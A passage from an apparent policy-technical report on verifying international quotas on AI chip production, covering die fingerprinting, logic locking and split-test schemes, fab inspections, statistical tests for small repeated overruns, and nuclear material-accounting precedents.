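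A better identifier comes from the manufacturing process. Two transistors with the same design always come out slightly different, and the differences are random, so nobody can reproduce them on purpose. Some chip designs include a small circuit that turns these differences into a number, while others need no extra circuit. Koushanfar gives the example of two copies of a circuit with four logic gates. Each gate leaks slightly more or less current than intended, so the copies differ in total leakage. By measuring the total under several inputs, a tester can work out how much each gate contributes, and these values serve as a fingerprint.

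A fingerprint missing from the fab's declared list proves that the fab made an undeclared chip, but somebody has to have the chip in hand first. Wei, Koushanfar and Potkonjak (2011), in *Integrated Circuit Digital Rights Management Techniques Using Physical Level Characterization*, went a step further and tried to estimate a fab's total output from samples, with a method that biologists use to count fish. The auditor buys some chips, records their fingerprints, returns them to the market and samples again. The estimate of the total is

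N = Σ(tᵢ × Mᵢ) / Σrᵢ

where tᵢ is the size of sample i, Mᵢ is the number of chips already recorded when the auditor draws it, and rᵢ is the number in it that the auditor has seen before. If an auditor records 20,000 accelerators and a second sample of 20,000 contains 400 of them, the estimate is a million.

With a surplus of 5 per cent, the second sample would contain about 381 known chips instead of 400, and chance alone moves that count by about 20 either way. In simulations that sampled 0.5 per cent of the chips, Wei and colleagues estimated a population of ten million to within 2.2 per cent and a population of one million to within 15 per cent. They repeated each experiment 100 times and combined the results, so an auditor with one round of samples would get a less accurate estimate, too imprecise to detect overruns of a few per cent.

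If the fab has to register every chip, the auditor can skip the estimate and look for unregistered chips. When 5 per cent of the chips in circulation are unregistered, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Both methods work only if the surplus chips are in circulation. Pirates sell their extra chips, but a government building a secret cluster would keep its extra chips out of circulation, so no sample would include them.

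Owners may also object to chips having unique identities. Intel gave each Pentium III processor a readable serial number, and in 1999 privacy groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission after it emerged that websites could read the number even when the owner had switched it off. Koushanfar writes that Intel quietly left the serial number out of the next generation.

### Locks, keys and feigned failures

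Active metering adds a lock that keeps a chip from working until the rights holder, usually the designer, supplies a key. One kind of lock is hidden in the chip's control logic. The designer adds thousands of useless states, the chip powers up in one of them, and only the designer knows the sequence of inputs that leads to normal operation. This takes little extra circuitry, because each added one-bit memory cell doubles the number of possible states.

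Another kind uses cryptography. The best-known scheme, EPIC ("Ending Piracy of Integrated Circuits", 2008), scatters extra gates through the circuit, each of which flips the signal passing through it unless it receives the right key bit. Every chip generates a random public and private key when it first powers up. The fab sends the public key to the designer, who uses it to encrypt the unlocking key so that only that chip can decrypt it. The designer therefore knows exactly how many chips it has unlocked.

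The designer doesn't know how many of the dies work, because a locked chip fails its tests and the fab has to unlock every die before it can test any. In the example above, the designer would issue 1,500 keys, one for each die, and the fab would again report that 900 passed. A fab can also start extra wafers and ask for more keys, blaming poor yield. Rahman, Forte and colleagues make this objection to the earlier locking schemes in general in *CSST* (2014). According to Tehranipoor's slides, the same objection applies to EPIC, which stops clones but not overproduction, because the number a chip sends out is random and doesn't show whether the chip works.

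Plaza and Markov (2014), in *Protecting Integrated Circuits from Piracy with Test-aware Logic Locking*, found another reason not to unlock chips inside the fab. Anyone with the test patterns and correct responses could usually recover the key by changing one bit at a time and keeping the changes that brought the outputs closer to the correct responses, although using the key would still require altering a mask. They proposed a lock that keeps the test responses the same whichever key is in place. The fab can then test dies before requesting keys, so it has no grounds for requesting one for a die that failed.

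### Secure Split-Test

Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly*, took the judgement away from the fab altogether. The fab still runs the tests, but the chip scrambles its own answers, and only the rights holder can tell whether they are right. In the original version the fab had to send a number from each die to the rights holder and wait for a test key before it could test that die. Rahman and colleagues considered this delay a serious obstacle to adoption, and their extension, the Connecticut Secure Split-Test, removes it:

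1. Each die on the wafer generates a random number and stores it permanently. The number locks the die's functions and scrambles its test outputs. The die releases the number only in encrypted form, which the rights holder alone can read.
2. The fab tests all the dies and sends the rights holder one batch of data, containing the die identities, the encrypted numbers and a condensed "signature" of each die's scrambled answers.
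3. The rights holder decrypts the numbers, computes the signature that a flawless die would have given in each case, and tells the fab which dies match.
4. The passing dies go to the packaging plant. The rights holder sends the plant a fresh random number, which changes the scrambling so that the plant cannot resubmit the fab's old answers.
5. The plant tests the packaged chips and returns the new signatures.
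6. The rights holder sends back a key for each chip that passed. Every key fits one chip only, and the rights holder can stop at any number it likes.

A fab can still make a good die look defective by sending a wrong signature, but that die will never receive a key, so the fab loses a chip instead of gaining one. Rahman and colleagues add that repeated false submissions would look like low yield and damage the fab's reputation. That is a weak deterrent under a quota, because a fab whose future limits depend on its reported yield might want that yield to look low.

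The good dies that received no key would also still exist, and would need only packaging and a key to be usable. They would be safer than unlocked dies only as long as the lock works and the keyholder is honest.

Rahman and colleagues tested the extension by simulating 40 chips of each of two standard benchmark circuits. They measured the share of output bits that differed between the scrambled and the true answers. The ideal is 50 per cent, because the fab then learns nothing from the scrambled output. On the larger circuit, with five scrambling gates at the outputs, the original scheme reached 10 per cent and the extension reached 38 per cent. With 40 gates, both reached about 49 per cent or more.

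The extra circuits take up little area. For a design of ten million gates, Rahman and colleagues calculated an overhead of 0.02 to 0.03 per cent for the original scheme. The extension needs 0.04 to 1.6 per cent, depending on the size of its scrambler, or less than 0.05 per cent if the scrambler comes after the stage that compresses the test results. If the overhead were 1.6 per cent on an 8 cm² die, the example fab of the previous section would lose about 3 per cent of its output, because each wafer would hold slightly fewer dies and each die would contain slightly more flaws on average.

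A simulation of 80 chips cannot support Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that their technique prevents chip piracy "completely". Plaza and Markov thought the original split test needed significant extra infrastructure for remote testing. They also wanted to move activation out of the fab without hampering yield optimisation, which may be the hardest problem for a leading process. If a fab cannot see which dies failed or how, its engineers lose much of the information behind the 7 per cent monthly improvement that Intel described. The rights holder could send diagnoses back, but full diagnoses would again let the fab work out its own yield.

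The published protocol also does not account for spare blocks. It compares one signature per chip and returns pass or fail, but a large AI chip with two dead blocks out of 120 can still be sold. A version for accelerators would probably need a separate signature for every block, and the rights holder would have to decide each chip's grade.

### Whether the locks hold

Later research added protections and found new weaknesses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain*, combined split test with a protective layer around the circuit, meant to prevent design theft as well as overproduction. In 2022, Engels, Hoffmann and Paar, in *A critical view on the real-world security of logic locking*, called logic locking, the general term for key-dependent circuits, an "alleged solution" to overproduction.

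The newest work gives quota designers little reason for confidence in chip locking. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) describes the usual arrangement today, in which locked chips go back to the design house, which loads their keys into tamper-proof memory, so that no unlocked chips are at the fab. But *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) notes that two families of attack have exposed weaknesses in many schemes. One deduces the key with software that solves logic problems, and the other reads it from physical side effects such as power use. A leaked key can give away the entire design. Locking can also introduce new weaknesses. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025) reports that a manual inspection of the MiG-V processor found that someone could misuse its locking hardware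 to extract a secret encryption key.

Such ideas can remain far from factory use. In split manufacturing, a related technique, two fabs each make some of a chip's layers, so that neither holds the full design. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) found that only a small percentage of the published proposals had been validated on fabricated chips, and that researchers could not measure yield because nobody mass-produced such chips.

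Even with a perfect lock, governments would have to agree on who holds the keys. Designers hold them in every scheme above. Under a quota, an international body would have to issue them, and the number of keys would be the limit on production. A fab could not exceed that limit by accident, because an unexpectedly high yield would only leave it with more locked dies. But the body would also decide whose chips worked, and it is hard to imagine either the United States or China accepting that for its most important hardware. Existing designs also lack such a lock, so any agreed scheme would have to wait for a new generation of chips.

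### What an inspector could check without locks

An inspectorate can also count dies as they move through the plant. Every finished wafer has a known number of die positions, and each yields either a good die or a reject. The hypothetical fab processed 2,778 wafers with 60 dies each, or 166,680 dies. It declared 100,000 good dies, so it should be able to show 66,680 rejects. If it has secretly removed another 5,000 good dies, it will have only about 61,700 rejects to show.

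This makes scrap the most useful thing in the fab for an inspector to examine, and it takes up little room. A bare die the size of the H100's weighs about one and a half grams, so even the 1.23 million dies that the larger example fab rejects each year weigh less than two tonnes. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests having inspectors and unattended cameras watch the destruction of chips. Alternatively, the plant could store them until they are obsolete. Baker was discussing finished chips from data centres, but the procedure would work equally well for rejected dies. In the scheme of Rahman and colleagues, each die has an electronic identity that includes its coordinates on the wafer. This would let the inspector match each reject to a position on the fab's test map, provided the die still works well enough for its identity to be read.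 For dies that are too damaged, the fab could keep the rejects from each wafer together.

A full count does not show that the rejects are really bad. The fab might have recorded good dies as failures and left them in the bin for later. To find out, an inspector can retest a random sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one of n wrongly rejected dies, when the inspector retests a share p of all rejects, is

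1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies this kind of calculation to catching compromised security chips before they go into accelerators. In the quota case, if there were 5,000 good dies among the rejects, retesting one reject in a thousand (67 dies) would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 500 good dies, the chance would fall to 39 per cent, and the inspector would have to retest one in a hundred to raise it to 99 per cent again.

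Finding one good die in the scrap would prove little, because an honest fab's scrap contains some too. If a second test recovers 2 per cent of rejects, as the previous section assumed, a sample of 1,000 rejects from an honest fab would include about 20 good dies. A sample from the fab that had hidden 5,000 would include about 93, which is easy to tell apart from 20. If the fab had hidden only 500, the sample would include about 27, and the difference could easily be chance. The retests would also have to run on equipment that the fab does not control. The 2025 paper on security chips proposes automated, independent testing of every chip, overseen by staff on site. Extending this to accelerators would give an inspector the yield directly.

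Test maps offer an easier check. Real flaws bunch together, as Murphy noticed, so invented failures scattered evenly over the wafers would look wrong. A fab that knew about this check could imitate the bunching, so a map that looks right is weak evidence of honesty.

Baker proposes three ways to detect a fab that under-reports its production: instruments on the chip-making machines or their power supply, monitoring of the fab's purchases of materials, and permanent inspection at the gate. The first two would show how many wafers a fab ran, so they work well against secret extra wafers. They would not show how many good dies came off those wafers, the figure that the hypothetical fab falsified.

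Gate monitoring could catch the dies as they leave the fab. The precedent is the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving the former missile plants, but could not look inside the trucks or enter the sites. Missiles are large, but 5,000 H100-sized dies weigh about seven kilograms, so inspectors at a fab would have to check parcels as well as trucks. Bare dies also leave legitimately every day for packaging, so the gate check depends on sealed containers and a count at both ends of the trip. This is roughly what Scher and Thiergart call a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer and period of storage, alongside inventory audits.

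The last check compares dies with the parts they need. If an accelerator takes eight memory stacks and packaging yield is 98 per cent, 100,000 finished accelerators use about 816,000 stacks, of which 16,000 end up in failed packages. Finishing another 5,000 in secret would take about 41,000 more stacks, and the plant would have to explain why it had wasted three and a half times as many as expected. For 2,000 secret accelerators, the extra stacks would number about 16,000, roughly equal to the expected waste, and the inspector would need to see the failed packages to tell whether those stacks had been wasted or used. The check works better when the memory maker reports its shipments separately, particularly if it is in another country. It would not find good dies that a fab has set aside and not yet packaged.

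| Check | What it settles | What it leaves open | What it reveals about the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments on machines, purchase records | Number of wafers processed | How many dies work | Output of each line |
| Die identities and test maps | Which dies the fab called good | Whether the verdicts were honest | Defect density and where flaws occur |
| Retests of sampled rejects | Whether rejects really fail | Small numbers of hidden good dies | Test programs, parts of the chip's design |
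| Scrap count and witnessed destruction | Whether all the rejects are there, and stay out of use | Whether the good dies were all declared as such, if the map is false | Yield |
| Gate monitoring | Undeclared shipments | Small consignments | Delivery volumes and customers |
| Matching with memory and packaging parts | Number of accelerators a plant could have finished | Unpackaged dies, undeclared suppliers | Suppliers' volumes and customers' orders |

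Baker's rough estimates suggest that inspectors' time would not be the main expense. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 2,900 field inspections a year, and the leading chipmakers each report fewer than 20 modern fabs. But his estimate assumes that inspectors can verify production without stopping the line, and he warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. He counts at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to use many AI chips (something like 10,000 to 100,000 for a year) at undeclared locations, and thinks several of them could each detect a violation at least 90 per cent of the time. A fab that hid 2,000 chips a year would take five years to reach the low end of that range.

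Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than expense. The test maps that would best settle a dispute over yield also contain figures that TSMC and SK hynix withhold from their own shareholders, and the inspectors would include a rival government. A fab might agree to deposit encrypted test records on the day of each test and later open only the ones that an inspector picks at random. It could not then change the records afterward, and most of its data would stay sealed. Nuclear plants already make similar time-stamped "mailbox declarations" to the IAEA. Baker observes that nuclear inspectors can do their work without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles. He leaves open whether the same would be possible for AI, and at a fab the yield data are a large part of the valuable research.

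## Statistical theory of detecting small, repeated overruns

To test for an overrun, an inspector can subtract the output expected of an honest fab from what the fab made. Even if nobody cheats, this excess will be positive in some months and negative in others. Overruns are best measured in units of σ, the standard deviation of an honest fab's excess, because an overrun of 2σ is equally hard to detect in a large fab and a small one. Most of the theory comes from nuclear accounting, which tests for missing material, and the rest comes from factory quality control. Nobody has yet applied it to a chip quota.

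### A single test

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, build the test from two hypotheses. Carried over to a fab, one is that the fab is honest, so its excess averages zero. The other is that it deliberately added an amount M, so its excess averages M. The inspector sets a limit of zσ and raises an alarm if the excess is above it. If the excess follows a normal distribution, the probability of accusing an honest fab is

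1 − Φ(z)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. With z = 1.645, the probability is 5 per cent.

If the fab cheats, chance needs to supply only the rest of the distance to the limit, zσ − M. The detection probability is therefore

1 − Φ(z − M/σ) = Φ(M/σ − z)

The test is one-sided because only a deviation in one direction helps a cheat. If the fab hides its surplus, its declared output falls below the expected output, so the inspector runs the same test for a shortfall.

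| Deliberate overrun M | Detected at a 5% false-accusation rate (z = 1.645) | At 1% (z = 2.326) | At 0.1% (z = 3.090) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 13% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 1σ | 26% | 9% | 2% |
| 2σ | 64% | 37% | 14% |
| 3σ | 91% | 75% | 46% |
| 4σ | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| M needed for 95% detection | 3.3σ | 4.0σ | 4.7σ |

*Calculated from the formula.*

The 3.3σ in the last row has two equal parts. The limit is 1.645σ above zero, and the cheat's average has to be another 1.645σ above the limit for 95 per cent of outcomes to cross it. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, get the same figure for a plutonium plant, where σ is 4 kg and 3.3σ is 13.2 kg. They also say inspectors would detect a loss of 1.8 kg half the time, but that must be a slip, because their formula gives 1.645σ, or 6.6 kg.

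Nuclear inspectors usually set the limit higher than 1.645σ. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, put it at 2 to 3σ. At 3σ, an honest plant raises an alarm about once in 740 tests, but a plant that diverts exactly 3σ of material has an even chance of escaping detection. Burr and colleagues justify the normal distribution by the large number of separate measurement errors that add up in each balance. The same reasoning applies to chance differences between a fab's many lots, but not to a single change that affects every lot. The assumption of normality matters most when the limit is far out in the tail.

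A fab that passes the test may still have exceeded its quota. The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) gives the example of a hypothetical fuel plant with a σ of 3.28 kg of plutonium and 4.21 kg missing. The shortfall is 1.3σ, so there is no alarm. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true loss runs from −0.7σ to 3.2σ, which includes both zero and the 8 kg (2.4σ) that the inspectors were trying to detect. An alarm doesn't prove a violation either, and Avenhaus and Nakicenovic treat it as the start of a "second action level", an inquiry into whether someone diverted material.

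### The cost of testing often

More frequent tests can catch a cheat sooner, but each one adds a chance of falsely accusing an honest fab. If an inspector runs twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, an honest fab has a 0.95¹², or 54 per cent, chance of passing them all, so it faces at least one false accusation in 46 per cent of years. Testing more fabs has a similar effect. If ten honest fabs are each tested once a year at the same rate, at least one is falsely accused in 40 per cent of years.

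To bring the yearly false-alarm rate back to 5 per cent, the inspector has to set the rate for each monthly test at 0.43 per cent, which raises the limit from 1.645 to 2.63 monthly σ. The higher limit makes the monthly tests poor at catching small, steady overruns. If the months are independent, the yearly σ is √12, or 3.46, times the monthly one. A fab that exceeds its quota by half a monthly σ every month is over by 6 monthly σ after a year, which is 1.73 yearly σ. A single test of the year's total in December detects this 53 per cent of the time, while the twelve monthly tests together detect it only 18 per cent of the time. If the whole 6σ overrun came in one month, the December test would detect it equally often, but the monthly tests would almost never miss it.

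### Running totals and CUSUM charts

The inspector can add up the excesses from January and raise an alarm as soon as the total passes a limit. This keeps most of the yearly test's power without waiting for December. Checking the running total twelve times is less likely to falsely accuse an honest fab than running twelve separate tests, because successive totals share most of their data. A limit of about 6.2 monthly σ, compared with 5.7 for the single December test, gives a yearly false-accusation rate of 5 per cent. The running total detects a steady overrun of 0.5σ a month within the year about 51 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the single test. For a steady overrun of 1σ a month, the figures are 96 and 97 per cent.

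A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart drops the calendar altogether. It adds up only the part of each month's excess that is above a fixed allowance, and it never falls below zero, so a run of low months can't build up credit for a cheat to use later. The procedure is:

1. Start with C = 0.
2. Each month, divide the excess by the monthly σ to get y.
3. Replace C with max(0, C + y − k), where k is the allowance.
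4. Raise an alarm if C is above a limit h. Otherwise wait for the next month.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends setting k to half the shift that the inspector wants to catch quickly. The choice of h sets the rate of false alarms. Even an honest fab will eventually trigger an alarm if testing continues indefinitely, so designers use the average run length, which is the average number of months until an alarm, instead of a total false-accusation probability.

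In the following invented series, a fab reports honestly for three months and then under-reports by 1σ each month. The chart uses k = 0.5 and h = 3.6.

| Month | Excess (monthly σ) | CUSUM | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 4 (shaving starts) | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
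| 8 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 4.1 (alarm) | 6.1 |

No single month comes near the monthly limit of 2.63. The running total is still just under 6.2 in month 9 because it includes the low output of January and February, which the CUSUM has discarded.

The table below compares how long each rule takes to detect a steady shift. Under each limit, an honest fab would trigger about one false alarm in twenty years.

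| Rule | Average delay for 0.5σ a month | Average delay for 1σ a month |
|---|---|---|
| One test each December, limit 5.7σ | 22 months | 12 months |
| Monthly tests, limit 2.63σ | 60 months | 19 months |
| Running total from January, limit 6.2σ | 20 months | 7.5 months |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 3.6 | 23 months | 7.6 months |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 5.9 | 20 months | 8.5 months |

*Approximate calculations for independent months and shaving that starts in January. σ is the monthly value.*

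For the smaller shift, every rule except the monthly tests takes nearly two years to detect the shaving, because taking only 0.5σ a month leaves little evidence in any one year. The calendar-based rules also benefit from the January start. If shaving began in July, half of the December total would come from months without shaving, and the running total would have to overcome whatever variation had built up in the spring. The CUSUM's performance would change little.

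A CUSUM is slow to detect cheating that is already under way when the chart begins. The help pages for the statistics program JMP describe a remedy, giving C a "head start" above zero. This triggers an earlier alarm if the shift is present from the beginning and has little effect on an honest process. A head start would suit the first months of a quota, when inspectors know least about the fab.

### Why adding up months can fail

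Shaving m a month adds up to nm over n months, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to σ√n if the monthly variation is independent. The ratio of the two, (m/σ)√n, keeps growing, so any steady shaving, however slight, eventually becomes detectable. The inspector reaches 95 per cent detection after (3.29σ/m)² months, which is 11 months for shaving of 1σ a month and 43 months for 0.5σ.

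This is no longer true if part of the error is the same every month, for example because defect density stays below forecast all year or the inspector has the wrong figure for the true yield. If this shared part has standard deviation τ, its total over n months has standard deviation nτ. That grows as fast as the total shaved, so the ratio cannot exceed m/τ. Even with unlimited data, the detection probability cannot rise above Φ(m/τ − z).

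| Months added up | All variation independent | Shared part τ = 0.5σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% |
| 12 | 53% | 23% |
| 24 | 79% | 24% |
| 36 | 91% | 25% |
| No limit | 100% | 26% |

*Detection of shaving of 0.5σ a month by one test on the total at a 5 per cent false-accusation rate. The monthly σ is the same in both columns.*

In the right-hand column, the shared part makes up only a quarter of each month's variance, so an inspector looking at a single month would hardly notice it. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg find the same effect in their model of a plutonium plant with 60 five-day accounting periods. The σ of the 60-period total is 20.8 kg if the plant recalibrates its instruments after every period and 154 kg if it does not. Without recalibration, the loss that inspectors could detect with 95 per cent probability rises from about 69 kg to about 510 kg, even though each measurement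 is just as precise.

Inspectors can correct for a constant shared error by measuring a baseline. According to the German report *Evaluation of Test- and Estimation Procedures for the Detection of Material Losses*, tighter surveillance can guarantee a period without losses, and inspectors can then allow for the constant errors they find during that period. At a fab, inspectors would count and retest every die for a few months, then use ordinary checks to look for departures from the measured yield. The baseline would go out of date as the process improved, so they would have to repeat it or limit the method to mature processes.

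### A cheat who knows the test

The calculations so far assume that the fab shaves the same amount every month. A fab that knows the rule will choose the pattern that gives the lowest chance of detection, and the inspector has to expect this. If the inspector somehow knew the pattern, the best test would be a weighted sum of the months, with the most weight on those in which the fab took the most. For independent months, this ideal test has a detection probability of

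Φ(√(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₁₂²)/σ − z)

where m₁ to m₁₂ are the monthly amounts. A fab that takes a total of 6σ in one month is almost certain to be caught. Taking 3σ in each of two months gives 99.5 per cent, and 0.5σ in each of twelve months gives 53 per cent. For a fixed total, the sum of squares is smallest when all the amounts are equal, so an even spread is the fab's best choice. Against an even spread, the ideal test is the plain yearly total. Neither side can then do better by changing its plan, and game theorists call such a point a saddle point.

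*On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981) showed that, in nuclear accounting, dividing a year into shorter periods does not raise the guaranteed probability of detection. This result assumes a fixed false-accusation rate and a cheat who picks the pattern hardest to detect. The best test uses only the sum of the periods' results. That remains true if the periods' errors are correlated, though the hardest pattern to detect is then no longer exactly even, because the cheat takes more in periods whose errors move most closely with the others.

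Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to accounting software, illustrates the result with a rule that aims to detect a loss within three months. Monthly balances would not raise the maximum probability of detecting a loss spread over those months. According to the guide, the result also applies across space, so separate balances for parts of a plant don't help detect a loss spread over all of them. The result does not apply to abrupt losses, and smaller balances still help inspectors find out where and when material disappeared.

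For a quota, the result favours a yearly total over monthly limits, provided that the inspectors can wait. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg describe the conflict plainly: the test is most powerful at the end of the period, but an early alarm requires intermediate tests. They work out how much power the early tests cost in a two-period example, with a total loss of 3.3σ and a 5 per cent false-accusation rate:

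| Rule | Loss split evenly | All of it in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One test on the total | 95% | 95% |
| Running total, tested after each period | 93.6% | 92.6% |
| Each period's residual, tested separately | 88% | 99.9% |

A residual is the part of a period's result that earlier results do not predict. The running total loses only a few points of detection probability and does not perform badly against any pattern of overruns. Its worst case is a cheat who waits until the last period, and the inspector can calculate the detection probability for that case in advance. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, also finds the running total weaker against losses late in the sequence.

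In the same study, if the 60-period plant with uncorrected shared errors loses 50 kg evenly over all 60 periods, even the best test has only a 9 per cent chance of detecting the loss. If it loses the same 50 kg over 40 of the periods, a CUSUM on the residuals detects the loss at least 96 per cent of the time. A constant loss looks exactly like a constant measurement error, but a loss that starts or stops changes the series. A test on the running total is nearly as good as the best test against the constant loss, but it detects the 40-period loss only 6 to 12 per cent of the time.

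A fab that wants to shave should therefore start on the first day of the agreement and never change the amount. If the inspectors forecast its yield from its own past results, the forecast will already include the shaving. Starting later is riskier, but probably much less so than the 96 per cent suggests, because that figure assumes that shared errors stay fixed for a year and a half and that inspectors know exactly how the errors of different periods are correlated. An honest improvement in yield can also come in a step, with the same shape as the start of shaving.

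No single rule is best against every pattern, and the study recommends pairing one test on the running total with one on the residuals. Shoman reports that a CUSUM on the residuals has performed well against a wide range of loss patterns. Running each test at a 2.5 per cent false-accusation rate keeps the total rate at or below 5 per cent, but raises the overrun that each test detects 95 per cent of the time from 3.3σ to 3.6σ. Adding every available test would be a mistake, because an honest fab would be exposed to the false alarms of all of them.

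A cheat can also divide the overrun between methods. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic consider a plant operator who either takes material openly and hopes measurement error will cover the loss, or falsifies the records so that the books balance. In a fab, the equivalents are recording the excess chips as made and reporting good dies as scrap. Suppose the inspector has one test for each method, the tests' errors are independent with the same standard deviation σ, and the joint false-accusation rate is 5 per cent. A cheat who takes 3σ by one method is caught 86 per cent of the time. Taking 1.5σ by each method lowers the detection probability to 54 per cent. If the inspector instead tests the sum of the two results, the probability is 68 per cent however the cheat divides the overrun.

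### Tests on the shape of the data

A fab that stays within every limit on the total may still leave odd patterns in its records. The IAEA's manual classifies tests for such patterns as supplemental. They include checks on whether the differences between two sets of measurements follow a normal distribution and come in random order. An honest fab can easily fail either check, because improving yields create a trend in the results and a mixture of old and new machines produces a distribution with two peaks.

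Invented or adjusted figures may vary too little. A fab that conceals the surplus from good months and uses some of it to fill gaps in bad ones would report a steadier output than its process can deliver. The manual has a variance test that would catch this, although inspectors mainly use it to check whether they have estimated measurement error correctly. It adds up the squared deviations from the average and divides by the expected variance:

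Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / σ²

For twelve monthly figures and a 5 per cent false-accusation rate, the result should fall between 3.8 and 21.9, so a series is suspiciously smooth if its standard deviation is less than 59 per cent of the expected one. The test needs a reliable σ. If inspectors estimated it while the process was new and erratic, the mature process will look too smooth. Honest fabs also deliberately smooth their output to meet delivery dates, by adjusting wafer starts or holding stock. The yields of individual lots are better to test than monthly output because a fab has no ordinary way to even them out.

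Another sign is bunching, an excess of results just below a limit and a shortage just above it. Suppose that a rule allows a weekly excess of 1σ, and that over three years 20 weeks fall within a quarter of a σ of the limit, 16 below it and 4 above. If a week near the limit were equally likely to fall on either side, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.6 per cent. But an honest fab has more results just below the limit than just above it, because large excesses are rarer than small ones. With a normal distribution, 56 per cent of the weeks near the limit would fall below it, and the probability of such a split would be 2.4 per cent. An inspector who assumed an even split would therefore overstate the evidence about fourfold.

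A fab that closes its packaging line on reaching the quota will finish just below it every time, so bunching in finished output can reflect compliance. Bunching is more suspicious in figures that the fab should not be able to control so finely, such as the share of dies that fail on each wafer. Even there, an automatic rule that scraps or retests wafers below a certain yield can produce a gap in the data.

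Comparing a fab with sister fabs, which run the same process, addresses the shared variation that makes the other tests fail. The closest precedent in the IAEA's manual is the shipper-receiver test, which checks whether two parties' figures for the same material differ by more than their combined errors allow. The comparison between fabs is looser because they measure different dies, but it subtracts any change that affects both.

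Suppose each fab's own variation has a standard deviation of 1σ, and changes common to all the fabs add variation with a standard deviation of 2σ. A fab that overproduces by 3σ is caught 38 per cent of the time when judged alone, 68 per cent when compared with one sister fab, and 85 per cent when compared with the average of four sister fabs. Without the common changes, comparison with one sister fab would lower detection from 91 to 68 per cent, because it adds the sister's own variation.

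Honest sister fabs can differ in yield because one receives an improved recipe months before the others, runs newer machines or makes a product with more spare blocks. A fixed gap between two fabs therefore proves little, but a gap that opens without a matching entry in either fab's engineering records is more suspicious. The comparison also depends on at least one of the fabs being honest. Sister fabs usually belong to one company and may answer to one government, and if they all shave by the same amount, comparing them will not reveal it.

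## The record of nuclear plants in accounting for missing material

Plants that process plutonium and uranium have the same problem as a fab under a quota, because even an honest operator's books never balance exactly and someone could hide a theft in the discrepancy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, has worked with such books since the 1970s, so there is a record of how well such accounting works in practice.

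### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors define material unaccounted for (MUF) as the stock on record minus the stock found. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If its staff measure only 117 kg, the MUF is 3 kg. Small MUF entries are routine. CNIC's *Japan’s Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, from a Japanese citizens' group, lists for one facility 5.9 kg sent to waste, 4.3 kg recovered from waste, 1.6 kg lost to radioactive decay and 1.0 kg unaccounted for.

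Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980), in *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems*, worked through a theft small enough to hide in the gap. They simulated ten successive balances at a plant where a thief takes 25 g before each one. The measurement errors give the ten-balance total a σ of 100 g. The balances came out at 47, 2, −109, 76, 2, 40, 62, −20, 34 and 18 g, which add up to 152 g. The alarm limit for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is 165 g, so an inspector would have found nothing wrong with 250 g gone. (On average, this test would catch the theft four times in five.)

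A sequential test did better on the same figures. The inspector raises an alarm if the total goes above an upper limit, clears the plant if it falls below a lower limit, and waits for more data if it is in between. The total was between the limits after ten balances, and after twelve it had reached 271 g and crossed the upper limit.

An operator who wants to steal material doesn't have to rely on luck to hide the loss. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists "MUF tuners", which are entries such as waste transfers, discards and corrections to earlier figures that affect the total for material unaccounted for (MUF). If nobody verifies these entries, the operator can adjust them until the MUF looks innocent. A fab could adjust its figures for scrapped wafers and rejected dies in the same way.

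### Significant quantities and detection goals

The IAEA judges a loss against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on the enrichment, which is the share of the isotope uranium-235. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, such as reactor fuel. These amounts allow for material lost in making a bomb part.

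Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, cautions against reading the agency's significant quantities as the minimum needed for a weapon. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. The IAEA's uranium figures have not changed since its first glossary in 1980. Moore suggests that such figures stay the same partly for a practical reason, because halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often and the agency is chronically short of money.

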